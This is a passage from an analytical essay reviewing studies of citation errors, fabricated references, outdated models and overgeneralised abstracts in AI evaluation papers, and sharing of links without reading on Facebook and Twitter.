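*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) is a much larger audit of the claims that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw from nature. Authors usually put these numbers in the first lines of a paper to show that its subject matters, and hardly anyone disputes them. The World Bank has used the 70% figure to argue that water will have to move from farms to homes and industry.

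Puy and colleagues searched a research database for documents whose full text contained the key words of each claim within 25 words of one another. When they checked the results, 616 of the 3,090 documents found for the food claim made that claim, and 2,548 of the 3,734 found for the water claim made that one. The team added every work that these documents cited for the claim, and treated those works the same way. A document counted as having data if its authors had produced supporting figures themselves, through modelling or statistics.

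| | Food claim (40%) | Water claim (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the network | 768 | 2,925 |
| Paths ending in a document that lacks the claim | 40% | 30% |
| Paths ending in a document that makes the claim without data or a citation | 40% | 30% |
| Share of the network formed through amplification | about 80% | about 60% |

A further 11% of paths ended in documents that the team couldn't obtain, some of which may contain data. Puy and colleagues left all of these paths out of the amplification figures, which they therefore describe as conservative.

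The totals may also be too high, because the formula in the methods section counts documents instead of paths. For each kind of bad endpoint, it divides the number of documents that lead there, directly or through others, by the number of documents in the network. Adding the shares therefore counts a document twice if it cites both a dead end and an unsupported statement. About 30% of the documents are endpoints, which lead nowhere, so at most about 70% can lead to a bad one. The 80% total for the food claim suggests some double counting. The evidence that data are scarce doesn't depend on these totals, though. Puy and colleagues report that only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these numbers contained original data.

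One paper gave 23 citations for the 70% figure, but eight were dead ends, and none of the 39 citation paths starting from the paper led to data. At least six documents attributed the 40% figure to a 2014 United Nations report on water that doesn't contain it.

The oldest data source the team found for the food claim is a book by the Soviet hydrologist L'vovich, published in English in 1979. L'vovich projected that irrigated land would have to provide 40% of all grain by 2000, a figure that left out every other crop. Only one document in the network cites the book, so it probably did little to spread the number.

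Aquastat, a database run by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), is the most cited source for both claims, with about 5% of direct citations. Among the ten most cited sources, only Aquastat and another FAO database have any data of their own. But Aquastat's figures on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and FAO staff filled in nearly all of these figures or carried them forward from earlier years. A citation chain can therefore lead to a primary source whose evidence is weak.

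Claims also changed as they were cited. In about 9% of paths, an uncertain statement became a definite one. For example, one document reported that irrigation produces 40% of the world's food, citing a source that gave 40–45%. The opposite change occurred in about 8% of paths. If authors were exaggerating, the first change should have been much more common, so careless copying seems a better explanation. Some authors also confused water that farmers withdraw, part of which flows back into rivers, with water that they use up.

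Puy and colleagues then recalculated both numbers from the available datasets and models, varying the inputs across their plausible ranges. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize production ranged from 18% to 50%, and was below 40% in 80% of the simulations. Its share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, and was between 70% and 85% in 95% of the simulations. The 40% figure is therefore probably too high, at least for those two grains, while 70% is a reasonable if slightly low estimate. Both claims had spread through the same kind of poor citation, so auditing the citations alone couldn't have shown which number was more accurate.

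### How auditors choose their claims

Researchers do not choose claims to audit at random. Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, studied reviews of fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease, partly because a critic had long accused that field of selective citation. The analysis confirmed the accusation. Four trials had tested such diets by 1984, and only one supported them. Of 28 reviews that favoured the diets, 23 cited the supportive trial and none of the other three.

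Other audits have found less citation bias. In *Selective citation in scientific literature*, Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019) audited 169 papers on whether bisphenol A, a chemical in some food containers, harms human health, a topic they chose because it was controversial. Papers that concluded it was harmful were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that concluded it wasn't. In Greenberg's network, the average supportive data paper received more than twenty times as many citations as the average critical one. An author's prominence mattered more than the result in the bisphenol A network, where papers by the most cited authors had about three times the odds of being cited as papers by the least cited authors. Urlings and colleagues also mention a review of 52 studies of citation bias, of which 29 found bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. Greenberg's audit is therefore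 an extreme case and a poor guide to how biased citation normally is.

### How often references fail to support a statement

Checking a sample of references from many papers gives a better idea of how common citation errors are. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have taken references from journal articles, usually at random, and looked for quotation errors, meaning statements that the cited work doesn't support. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated an error rate of 25.4%. About half of the errors were major, meaning the source didn't support the statement at all. They left out studies of how one particular paper had been cited, because someone may have chosen that paper after noticing that others misquoted it.

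*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) updates the same two researchers' 2015 review. It covers 46 studies and 32,074 quotations, and puts the total error rate at 16.9% and the rate of major errors at 8.0%. The total rate is lower than in the 2015 review, mostly because the counting method changed. The 2015 review mostly divided errors by the number of references, while the update divided them by the number of citations in the text. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, on average 1.56 times in the studies that reported it. If an article has 100 references, cites them 156 times and makes 25 errors, the first method gives 25 errors per 100 references and the second gives 16 per 100 citations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 studies the new way, they got 17.0%, and they found no improvement over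 time.

Mogull (2017) had already corrected the same problem in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* and arrived at an error rate of 14.5%. The newer estimates are better, but Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of citations for 22 of their studies. Those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the rest, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than 16.9%.

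Some of these errors are minor, such as a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes citations of a review in place of the original study, which many auditors count as an error even when the statement is accurate. Major errors are more serious for a claim that passes through a long chain of citations. If each step had an independent 8% chance of introducing a major error, a claim would have a 34% chance of picking up at least one in five steps.

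### Copied misprints

In *Read before you cite!* (2002), the physicists Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in citations to try to estimate how often authors read the papers they cite. They examined a famous 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 had a mistake in the volume, page number or year. Only 45 of these mistakes were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. The chance of repeating another author's misprint in a four-digit page number by accident is about 1 in 10,000, so nearly all of the repeats must have been copied.

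This means that 151 of the 196 authors copied the reference from somewhere else. If the other 45 all worked from the original, they make up 23% of the total (45/196). But some of the 45 may have made a new mistake while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury deal with this by assuming that authors copy a misprinted reference as often as a correct one. The average misprint led to about 3.4 copies (151/45). If each reference taken from the original also led to 3.4 copies, then 1 in 4.4 references came from the original, again 23%. After further corrections, they concluded that only about 20% of the people citing the paper had read it.

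Many people objected that an author can copy a reference and still read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that this must be rare, because a person with the paper in hand has little reason to copy its details from somebody else. But they also counted anyone who had looked up the reference in a trusted database as a reader, whether or not that person had opened the paper. Their method therefore detects copying, and whether an author read the paper has to be inferred from that. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2004) more cautiously describes their "readers" as non-copiers. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) accepts that nobody can rigorously prove that copiers didn't read the paper, but still calls them non-readers. It estimates the non-copying share for twelve papers at 11% to 58%, and concludes that authors copy 70–90% of citations.

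The method also works only for famous papers, because citations to other papers don't contain enough misprints. Physicists may know a famous result from textbooks and feel little need to reread the original, so authors may well read a larger share of the obscure papers they cite.

Identical citation errors can also come from a shared reference tool. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the same wrong title for AugMix, a machine learning paper, in 16 conference papers. They traced it to OpenReview, a website that hosts papers and reviews, where the button that produces a ready-made reference gave the wrong title. Someone could have read all of AugMix there and still repeated the error by using the button.

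### References to papers that don't exist

Language models can produce references to papers that don't exist, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked every paper from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021, before such models were widely available, and again in 2025. They looked for references whose titles didn't appear at the cited location. They found none in the 2021 papers and 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. The share of affected papers ranged from under 2% to nearly 6% across the conferences. Some of these references were to real papers with reworded titles, so fewer than 6% of papers cited work that didn't exist.

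Bienz and colleagues couldn't prove that AI was responsible. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none of the papers disclosed using it for references. In one paper, the authors acknowledged using AI only for grammar, but a link to a real source still carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT.

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530 references with poorly matching titles, and sixteen people spent about a month checking those by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, about one in 3,000 of all the references. Of these, 603 were impossible to trace and the rest had seriously wrong details. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Authors were already citing untraceable papers before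 AI could have been the cause, so only the increase is plausibly due to AI. Xu and colleagues probably missed some invalid references, because their software passed any reference whose title was close to that of a real paper.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported more than 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, or about 1% of that year's papers at one of the largest AI conferences. The organisers replied that a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and Baethge and Jergas make the same point about quotation errors in medicine. This is fair for a paper's own experimental results, which don't depend on whether a cited work exists. An invented reference matters more when it is the only support for a statement that readers will repeat. It also shows that no author or reviewer caught the error, which gives readers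 some reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 usable responses. Of these, 39 (41.5%) said they pasted ready-made references into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17%) said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who had worked as reviewers, 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly. The sample is small, and the real figures may be worse because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

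The survey also suggests that copying works differently now than in Simkin and Roychowdhury's data. Only about 5% of respondents said they mainly took references from other papers, while 73% used the citation button in Google Scholar. A mistake in one database can therefore reach many authors who have never seen each other's papers. When Xu and colleagues asked who was mainly responsible for getting citations right, 86 of the 94 respondents said the authors and three said the reviewers.

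## Audits of how AI papers state their findings

An accurate citation can still spread a misleading claim if the cited paper's abstract overstates what its experiments showed. Citation audits don't count this as an error, because the claim does appear in the source. Finding it requires comparing what a paper tested with what its abstract concludes. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) made this comparison in *Frontier Lag* for thousands of papers that test language models on practical tasks. They posted the audit in May 2026 and revised it that September, correcting several figures.

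### How old the tested models were

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a free index of research, for papers published between January 2022 and the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". The search returned 112,303 records. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Most of these papers were about medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. The search probably found only about 60% of the papers it should have.

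The audit measured models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmark scores into one number. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each paper's gap is the score of the best model available to the public when the test was run, minus the score of the best model in the paper. A paper that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the best available model has a gap of 12.63 points.

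The median gap across the 12,668 papers whose models had scores was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the typical paper tested a model roughly ten months behind the best available. The gap also grew by about 4 points with each publication year.

These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave their test dates, so the audit assumed a test date six months before publication for the rest. Also, 1,897 papers identified their main model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even in papers from 2025.

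| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) | Roughly, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 | 10 |
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 | 14 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 | 4 |
| Only papers that state their test date | 3.52 | 3 |
| Papers that say only "ChatGPT" are left out | 7.49 | 7 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 | 2 |

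Gringras and Salahshoor checked the second assumption against 189 papers whose full text named the version of ChatGPT. The assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. But the audit scored each paper by the best model that paper tested, which makes the gap look smaller for papers that also tested weaker models. The typical paper clearly lagged behind the best models, but ten months is probably an overestimate.

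A model's settings can affect its performance as much as its age does. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21% of the 524 full papers that tested such a model reported whether the mode was on.

### Why the models were old

*Frontier Lag* can't separate the effect of slow publication, the obvious explanation for the gap, from other causes, because it compared different papers from different years. The size of the gap also depends on how much delay one assumes, as the table shows. The first version attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer review, but the revision withdrew this estimate. Gringras and Salahshoor think the cost of the best models and limited access to them plausibly contributed, but they didn't measure either.

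Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, are more confident that delay isn't the main cause, and conclude that researchers running trials choose old models. Among 5,775 medical papers, the average time between the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old by publication, compared with three months for preprints. But 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other papers.

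This doesn't follow. By their own estimate, a trial takes one to two years from design to publication. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was widely used, could easily have published after OpenAI moved on, and the analysis would count that as choosing a discontinued model. Excluding such trials removes many of the cases in which delay did the most harm. Only 22 trials remained in the comparison that found no difference.

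### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalise from the models tested to AI or language models as a class. Results from old models would mislead fewer readers if abstracts made clear which models the results were about.

In the first count, DeepSeek's model flagged about 42% of the abstracts as general. To correct for the model's errors, the two authors each coded a sample by hand without seeing the other's answers, and an AI model settled their disagreements under the direction of one of them. In this sample, DeepSeek's model had flagged about 75% of the general abstracts and about 5% of the specific ones. If the true share of general abstracts is *s*, the model should therefore flag 0.75*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) of all abstracts. Setting this equal to 0.42 gives an *s* of about 0.53. The published calculation is more detailed but gives nearly the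 same answer. Using only one coder's answers would have given an estimate of 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder.

Generalising is also becoming more common. Across 18,565 abstracts, the odds of it rose by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication, which would turn a share of 40% into 45% a year later. The hand-coded sample shows a rise too, from 42% of papers published in 2022–2024 to 60% of those from 2025–2026, so the trend doesn't come only from the AI coder. The audit can't show why authors generalise. They may believe that the model they tested is typical, be copying other abstracts, or want attention.

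Some of these generalisations are justified. A team that tests a dozen leading models has good grounds for a conclusion about language models, but the audit counts its abstract the same way as one based on a single cheap model. Gringras and Salahshoor also calculated a stricter measure for fields where they expect a comparison with human performance. It counts only papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind, used weak settings or left important ones out, and drew a general conclusion without any human comparison. Of 8,921 papers, 8.9% met all these conditions.

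### How a headline gets to "AI can't" or "AI can"

Gringras and Salahshoor describe a composite case based on the papers they read. A team asks GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, to diagnose patients from written descriptions. The model has no worked examples, web search or reasoning mode. Suppose it names the right illness in 55 of 100 cases. The abstract reports that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", which omits the model and its settings and describes 55% accuracy as failure. A science reporter then changes "LLMs" to "AI" for the headline. A doctor who reads it concludes that the tools available to her today can't diagnose patients.

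The experiment may have been sound, but it is weak evidence about the best current systems. Suppose this weak setup had a 95% chance of doing badly if those systems can't diagnose patients, and an 80% chance if they can. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A doctor who started out 50% confident that the best systems can't diagnose patients should now be only 54% confident.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a study in which Oxford researchers found that AI often gave people wrong health advice. The journalist Kevin Roose pointed out that they had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all of which were old by the time the study came out. The researchers had named their models, so any loss of detail happened later. The finding might still hold for newer models, because according to Axios, most of the bad advice resulted from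 how people asked their questions, and a newer model might not fix that.

The same step produces claims that are too favourable. If GPT-4o mini answered 90 out of 100 multiple-choice exam questions correctly, an abstract could say that language models match specialists, and a headline could say that AI can diagnose patients. Testing an older model matters less here, because newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones. The mistake is to infer from exam scores that a model can diagnose patients. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* warns that poorly designed benchmarks can mislead developers and regulators about how capable or safe AI systems are. Only 16% of the studies in the review it describes used statistical methods to compare models, so some models reported as better may have scored higher by chance.

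Showing that AI can do a task is also easier than showing that it can't. One success shows that some system can do the task, at least under those conditions, but a better system might succeed where the tested one failed. Testing old models should therefore lead people to underestimate AI more often than to overestimate it.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, though they had predicted this before collecting their data. The average difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points in that direction to 0.20 in the predicted one. This is evidence against the suspicion that sceptics pick weak models to get the answer they want. Because they reran no experiments, their audit doesn't show that the negative results would hold for better models.

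### Counting sensational words

Another way to look for exaggeration is to count promotional words, as Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) did for abstracts from the AI conference NeurIPS in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*. They counted words that stress qualities such as importance, novelty, rigour, scale or usefulness. Between 2015 and 2024, the rate rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words. In a 200-word abstract, that is a rise from about two such words to more than three.

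Rangarajan and Krishnan compared NeurIPS papers with machine learning papers on the preprint site arXiv, arXiv papers from all other fields, and medical papers in the PubMed database. The rate rose more slowly in the other arXiv fields, and the difference between machine learning and those fields widened faster after 2022. They suggest that AI writing assistants, which became popular around then, are adding the hype. The timing fits, but they didn't check which authors had used one.

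Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found a similar rise across 17 million papers in all 23 fields they studied. The rise sped up after 2023 and was associated with words that AI models overuse, such as "delve" and "underscores". Both studies seem to have taken the promotional words they counted from research by Neil Millar and colleagues on hype in medicine, so any fault in that research would affect them too.

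The list that Cunningham and colleagues used includes "novel", "robust", "significant" and "efficient", some of which also have technical meanings. In a machine learning paper, a robust model may be one that still works when its input is slightly altered, and an efficient algorithm is one that needs little computing time. An author who calls a difference statistically significant is reporting a test result. As more papers study robustness or efficiency, the count of these words will rise even if nobody exaggerates.

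Counting promotional words also misses overstatement in plain language, such as "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" or "Pilot-4 now fixes most software bugs". It doesn't measure whether praise is deserved, either. Models improved enormously between 2015 and 2024, and some of the papers that called their results important were right. Polishing an abstract with an AI assistant may also add promotional words without changing the claim. The NeurIPS figures are therefore good evidence that the style of abstracts has changed, but weak evidence that their claims have become less accurate.

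### Comparing abstracts with discussion sections

A better standard of comparison is a paper's discussion section, where authors usually explain the limits of their results. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether abstracts make stronger claims than discussion sections. Thelwall took articles from eight journals published by MDPI, with a random sample of 5,000 from each of the larger ones. Thelwall gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the full text of each article and had it identify the main result, then rate how strongly the author claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). About 14,000 articles received all three scores.

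In six of the journals, which covered agronomy, electronics, mathematics, healthcare, chemistry and sustainability, the claim was weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract or the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. The humanities result is based on only 193 articles, because few of the others had all three sections.

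No human checked the ratings. Thelwall argues that this wasn't necessary because the aim was to learn how an AI model would interpret the text when summarising research. But the model read each article whole and scored all three sections in one answer, so it may have scored discussions lower because it associates them with caution. A better test would show the model each section separately, without its heading. AI ratings can also differ from other measures. Rangarajan and Krishnan had six models rate the readability of NeurIPS abstracts. Their ratings changed little before 2022 and improved afterwards, although standard readability formulas showed a long decline.

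None of the eight journals specialises in AI, so the result may not apply to AI papers. If it does, people who read only the abstract will tend to be too confident in the finding. That could make AI look more capable than it is if the finding is that a model succeeded, or less capable if the finding is that it failed.

Papers can therefore understate what AI can do as well as overstate it. The capability gap in *Frontier Lag* mostly indicates a risk of understatement, while its 52.5% figure includes general claims that could err in either direction. The NeurIPS count covers only promotional language, and Thelwall's ratings measure confidence in a result, whatever the result was. None of these studies checked the claims against what the best models could do, so they can't show whether overstatement or understatement is more common.

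## Platform data on sharing without reading

Audits of papers show what people wrote, but not what they opened before writing it. Social media companies have slightly better evidence, because they log clicks on links. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to study more than 35 million links that people posted publicly on Facebook between 2017 and 2020. About 75% of the times someone forwarded one of these links, they hadn't clicked on it (a "share without click").

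### Where the 75% comes from

Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave the researchers aggregated data rather than records of individual people. Each row of the table covers one link, one month and one group of users, such as women aged 35 to 44 who follow moderately conservative pages. Facebook's *Private environment data tables* lists one column for the number of users in the group who shared the link and another for the number who shared it without clicking on it. The overall rate is the total of the second column divided by the total of the first. Advanced Science News' *Study finds 75% of Facebook links shared without clicking or reading* (2025) reports that 76.71% of 56.4 billion shares, or about 43 billion, were made without clicking.

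Facebook added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021) reports that the noise on each share count has a standard deviation of 14, so a row with a true count of 20 could easily show 5 or 35. These errors mostly cancel out in a total of billions. A bigger limitation is that the dataset leaves out links with fewer than about 100 public shares, which probably excludes most technical papers about AI.

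An earlier analysis of the same dataset, *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021), found a much lower rate, with about 42% of shares of the average US link coming from people who hadn't clicked. The results may differ only because the researchers interpreted the "shares" column differently. Bailey and colleagues took it to contain only shares by people who had clicked. Suppose a link has 100 in that column and 75 in the "shares without clicks" column. If the 100 includes the 75, the rate is 75%. If it doesn't, the link has 175 shares and the rate is 75/175, or 43%.

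Facebook defines the first column as the number of users who shared the link, with no mention of clicking, so the 75% reading seems more natural, though the definition doesn't explicitly rule out the other. The samples also differed. Bailey and colleagues learned after publication that Facebook had accidentally left out the half of US users who didn't follow enough political pages to get a political score.

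### What a missing click can't show

A person who shares an article without clicking on it may still have read it elsewhere, such as in the morning paper. Snyder acknowledged this in an interview with NJIT, the New Jersey university where she works. People who do click may not read the article, since they can close the page after two seconds. The first problem makes 75% too high as an estimate of unread shares, while the second makes it too low, and the data can't show which error is larger.

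The 75% also describes shares, not people. If one person shares 75 articles unread and 25 others each share one article they have read, 75% of the shares are unread, although 25 of the 26 people read what they shared. Group totals can't rule this out. Snyder still applied the figure to people, telling NJIT that many may assume users check political news before sharing it, but that "this study suggests 75% don't."

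*Sharing Without Caring, Using Social Media* (Dinerstein, 2024) reports that the rate of sharing without reading was between 75% and 77% in all five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative. Sundar and colleagues also found that political links got more unread shares when they were more extreme or closer to the user's own politics, and that partisans shared more of them unread than neutral users did. Since the rates were similar across groups, partisans probably had more unread shares mainly because they shared more political links.

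Liberals made the most unread shares of political links in 2017 and 2018, and very conservative users made the most in 2020. This could be a real change in behaviour, but *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* warns against reading trends from this dataset. When Facebook changes how it ranks posts, different links reach 100 shares and enter the data.

### How the coverage changed the findings

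The study's abstract also reports on 2,969 links that fact-checkers had rated false. It gives 76.94% for conservatives and 14.25% for liberals, without making clear what these are percentages of. The press release from Penn State, where Sundar works, is clearer. Users shared the false links more than 41 million times without clicking, and 76.94% of those shares came from conservatives. The paper's counts for each group, which Dinerstein quotes, confirm this:

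| Political group | Unread shares of false links | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 17.5 million | 43% |
| Moderately conservative | 14.0 million | 34% |
| Neutral | 3.6 million | 9% |
| Moderately liberal | 3.2 million | 8% |
| Very liberal | 2.6 million | 6% |

A weather website's article, *Surprise! 75% of social media shares are done without reading the content*, reported these figures as percentages of people, stating that 76.94% of conservative users "engaged in this behavior", compared with a little over 14% of liberal users. The figures were percentages of all unread shares of false links. If only 1% of conservatives had made all 31.5 million of their group's unread shares, the press release would still be correct, but the website's figure for conservatives would be about 77 times too high.

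Readers could also take "this behavior" to mean sharing any link without clicking, and wrongly conclude that liberals rarely do it. About three quarters of liberals' shares were unread too. The mistake is harder to spot because the figure for conservatives happens to be very close to the overall rate of 76.71%.

People much closer to the research made similar mistakes. The University of Florida's *Spreading Misinformation with Careless Sharing*, a summary from a co-author's university, describes the two percentages as "rates of sharing false information". *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content* (Dolan, 2024) quotes Sundar as saying that conservatives were five times more likely than liberals to share the false links. That figure is roughly 76.94 divided by 14.25, but a ratio of totals is a ratio of likelihoods only if the two groups are the same size. Conservatives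 also had more false links to share, because 76% to 82% of those links came from conservative news sites. Bailey and colleagues found that right-leaning users did share false links more often per view, so conservatives probably were more likely to share them, but the data don't establish that they were five times more likely.

Scimex's *3 in 4 Facebook 'shares' are by people who haven't read*, a summary for journalists, applied the 76–82% to all unread articles instead of just the false ones. Advanced Science News opened by saying that more than 75% of shared links "are never even clicked", which would mean nobody clicked on them. Dolan wrote that people were more likely to share false links unread than true ones, but Bailey and colleagues had found a slightly lower rate for false links than for US links in general, about 40% compared with 42%.

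Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The University of Florida puts the unread shares at more than 42 billion, which roughly fits 76.71% of 56.4 billion, but NJIT puts them at about 80 billion. The smaller count may cover only the 4,617 most popular websites, as Dinerstein describes it, and the larger one may cover every link. However, Advanced Science News describes the 56.4 billion as covering all websites and links. Many summaries, and the abstract itself, refer to 35 million "posts", but the dataset counts links, and 35 million posts couldn't easily account for 56 billion shares.

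*Reading Beyond Headline Rare For Most on Social Media, Study Finds*, unlike some other coverage, correctly gave the 77% and 14% as percentages of the 41 million unread shares. Failing to open the source can't explain all the errors, since the University of Florida's summary quotes the paper directly.

### Links that nobody clicked

Coverage of an earlier Twitter study made nearly the opposite mistake. *Social Clicks* (Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2016) estimated that 59% of the news links mentioned on Twitter got no clicks from Twitter users. The study followed links to the New York Times, the Huffington Post, the BBC, Fox News and CNN for a month in summer 2015. Most such links went through bit.ly, a link shortener that publishes click counts for each link. The final dataset covered 2.8 million shares and 9.6 million clicks.

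Gabielkov and colleagues found the links through a random 1% sample of tweets, which over-represents links that were tweeted often. A link tweeted once has a 1% chance of entering the sample, while one tweeted 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To correct for this, they weighted each link by one divided by its chance of being found, so a link tweeted once counted 100 times and one tweeted 100 times counted about 1.6 times. Before this correction, only 22% of the links had no clicks.

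The unclicked links were mostly obscure and made up just 15% of all shares. Because bit.ly counted clicks per link and not per person, the study can't show whether any particular sharer read the article. Someone who reads a story on the BBC's website and tweets it has no reason to click the new link. The results also cover only public tweets about five English-language outlets.

Journalists nevertheless turned the 59% into a claim about readers. Fortune (2016) wrote that the links went unclicked "including, it seems, by the people who share them". ClickZ's *Just because they're sharing, it doesn't mean they're reading* congratulated its readers on being among the 41% of people who read what they share, and quoted a Washington Post headline with the same mistake. In February 2018, the Newseum Institute tweeted that most people don't read an article before sharing it, citing the 59%. The statistician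 Thomas Lumley (2018) objected in *Read me first?* that most of the unclicked links had probably never been retweeted, and suspected that most of the news outlets sharing the study hadn't read it.

### How AI papers spread on X

Facebook users forwarding political news may be a poor guide to how AI researchers share papers. Researchers know more about the subject, and colleagues may notice if they promote a bad paper. Researchers also have far more papers to keep up with. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that regularly post new AI preprints to large audiences. Between December 2018 and October 2023, an account run by someone known as AK shared 9,171 different papers, and Aran Komatsuzaki's shared 1,273. Even if AK posted throughout that period, this comes to about five papers a day. Half of the papers the two accounts shared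 had been public for less than 24 hours. One person probably couldn't read that many papers closely, but the study didn't measure reading.

Weissburg and colleagues compared citations of papers shared by AK or Komatsuzaki with citations of matched papers that neither account had shared. Each match came from the same year and the same conference or journal, covered a similar topic, and had similarly prominent authors. They found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

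This doesn't prove that the posts caused the extra citations. AK and Komatsuzaki presumably choose papers they expect to interest people, and an interesting paper would get more citations anyway. Matching can remove only measured differences, which didn't include a paper's novelty or the publicity around it.

Weissburg and colleagues tried to check whether the shared papers were simply better by comparing the scores that conference reviewers gave them. The scores were similar, but only 939 of the 7,222 pairs had them. They then subtracted the difference in scores from the difference in citations. Before this adjustment, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half of papers. Afterward, the effect was smaller but still clearly above zero.

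The adjustment works only if hidden qualities affect review scores and citations by the same amount. A flashy result from a famous company might attract many citations without impressing reviewers, and the method would then overestimate the effect of the posts. It could also underestimate the effect if reviewers saw a post before scoring the paper. Randomised trials avoid these problems because researchers choose at random which papers to promote. Weissburg and colleagues cite two, both from other fields, that found no significant effect on citations. Those results may not apply to AI, where researchers use X more, or to accounts with so many followers.

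If the posts do have an effect, much of the field is finding its reading through the same source. AK had also shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared, so a paper's appearance on both accounts doesn't necessarily mean that two people picked it independently. None of these studies measured how often AI researchers open the papers they share, so it would be a mistake to apply Facebook's 75% to them. Counting clicks might not settle the question, because a researcher may have already read the paper on a preprint site.

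### What happens to a claim that people share unread

A Facebook user who shares a link without opening it has usually seen only the title and short description that the publisher wrote for it, and passes those on. The conditions of a test usually appear further down in the article, if at all. Someone who forwards "AI can now repair software on its own, researchers say" without opening it can't tell from the title that the model was Pilot-4, or that it had ten tries at each program. Likewise, people can forward "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" without learning that the researchers tested one cheap model.

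By Goldman's test for people who repeat a claim, unread shares also add little evidence that a headline is true. Suppose that 60 people would share a story unread and 25 others would open it first. Of those 25, 20 would share it if the article supports the headline and 5 would share it if it doesn't. The story then gets 80 shares if the article supports the headline and 65 if it doesn't, so a share from one of these 85 people has a likelihood ratio of 80/65, or about 1.2. A share from someone known to have opened the story first has a ratio of 20/5, or 4. People scrolling past usually can't tell whether the sharer opened the story, unless the post mentions a detail that appears only in the article.

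## Surveys and testimony on whose AI forecasts people adopt

People also repeat forecasts without assessing the reasons behind them. A person who is asked when AI will be able to do most human work may answer "around 2035" because a respected colleague said so, and the listener usually can't tell whether the answer came from a colleague or from a month of research. Researchers can't detect this copying from clicks, so most of the evidence comes from people's own accounts of how they reached their views.

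### The worry about ten people

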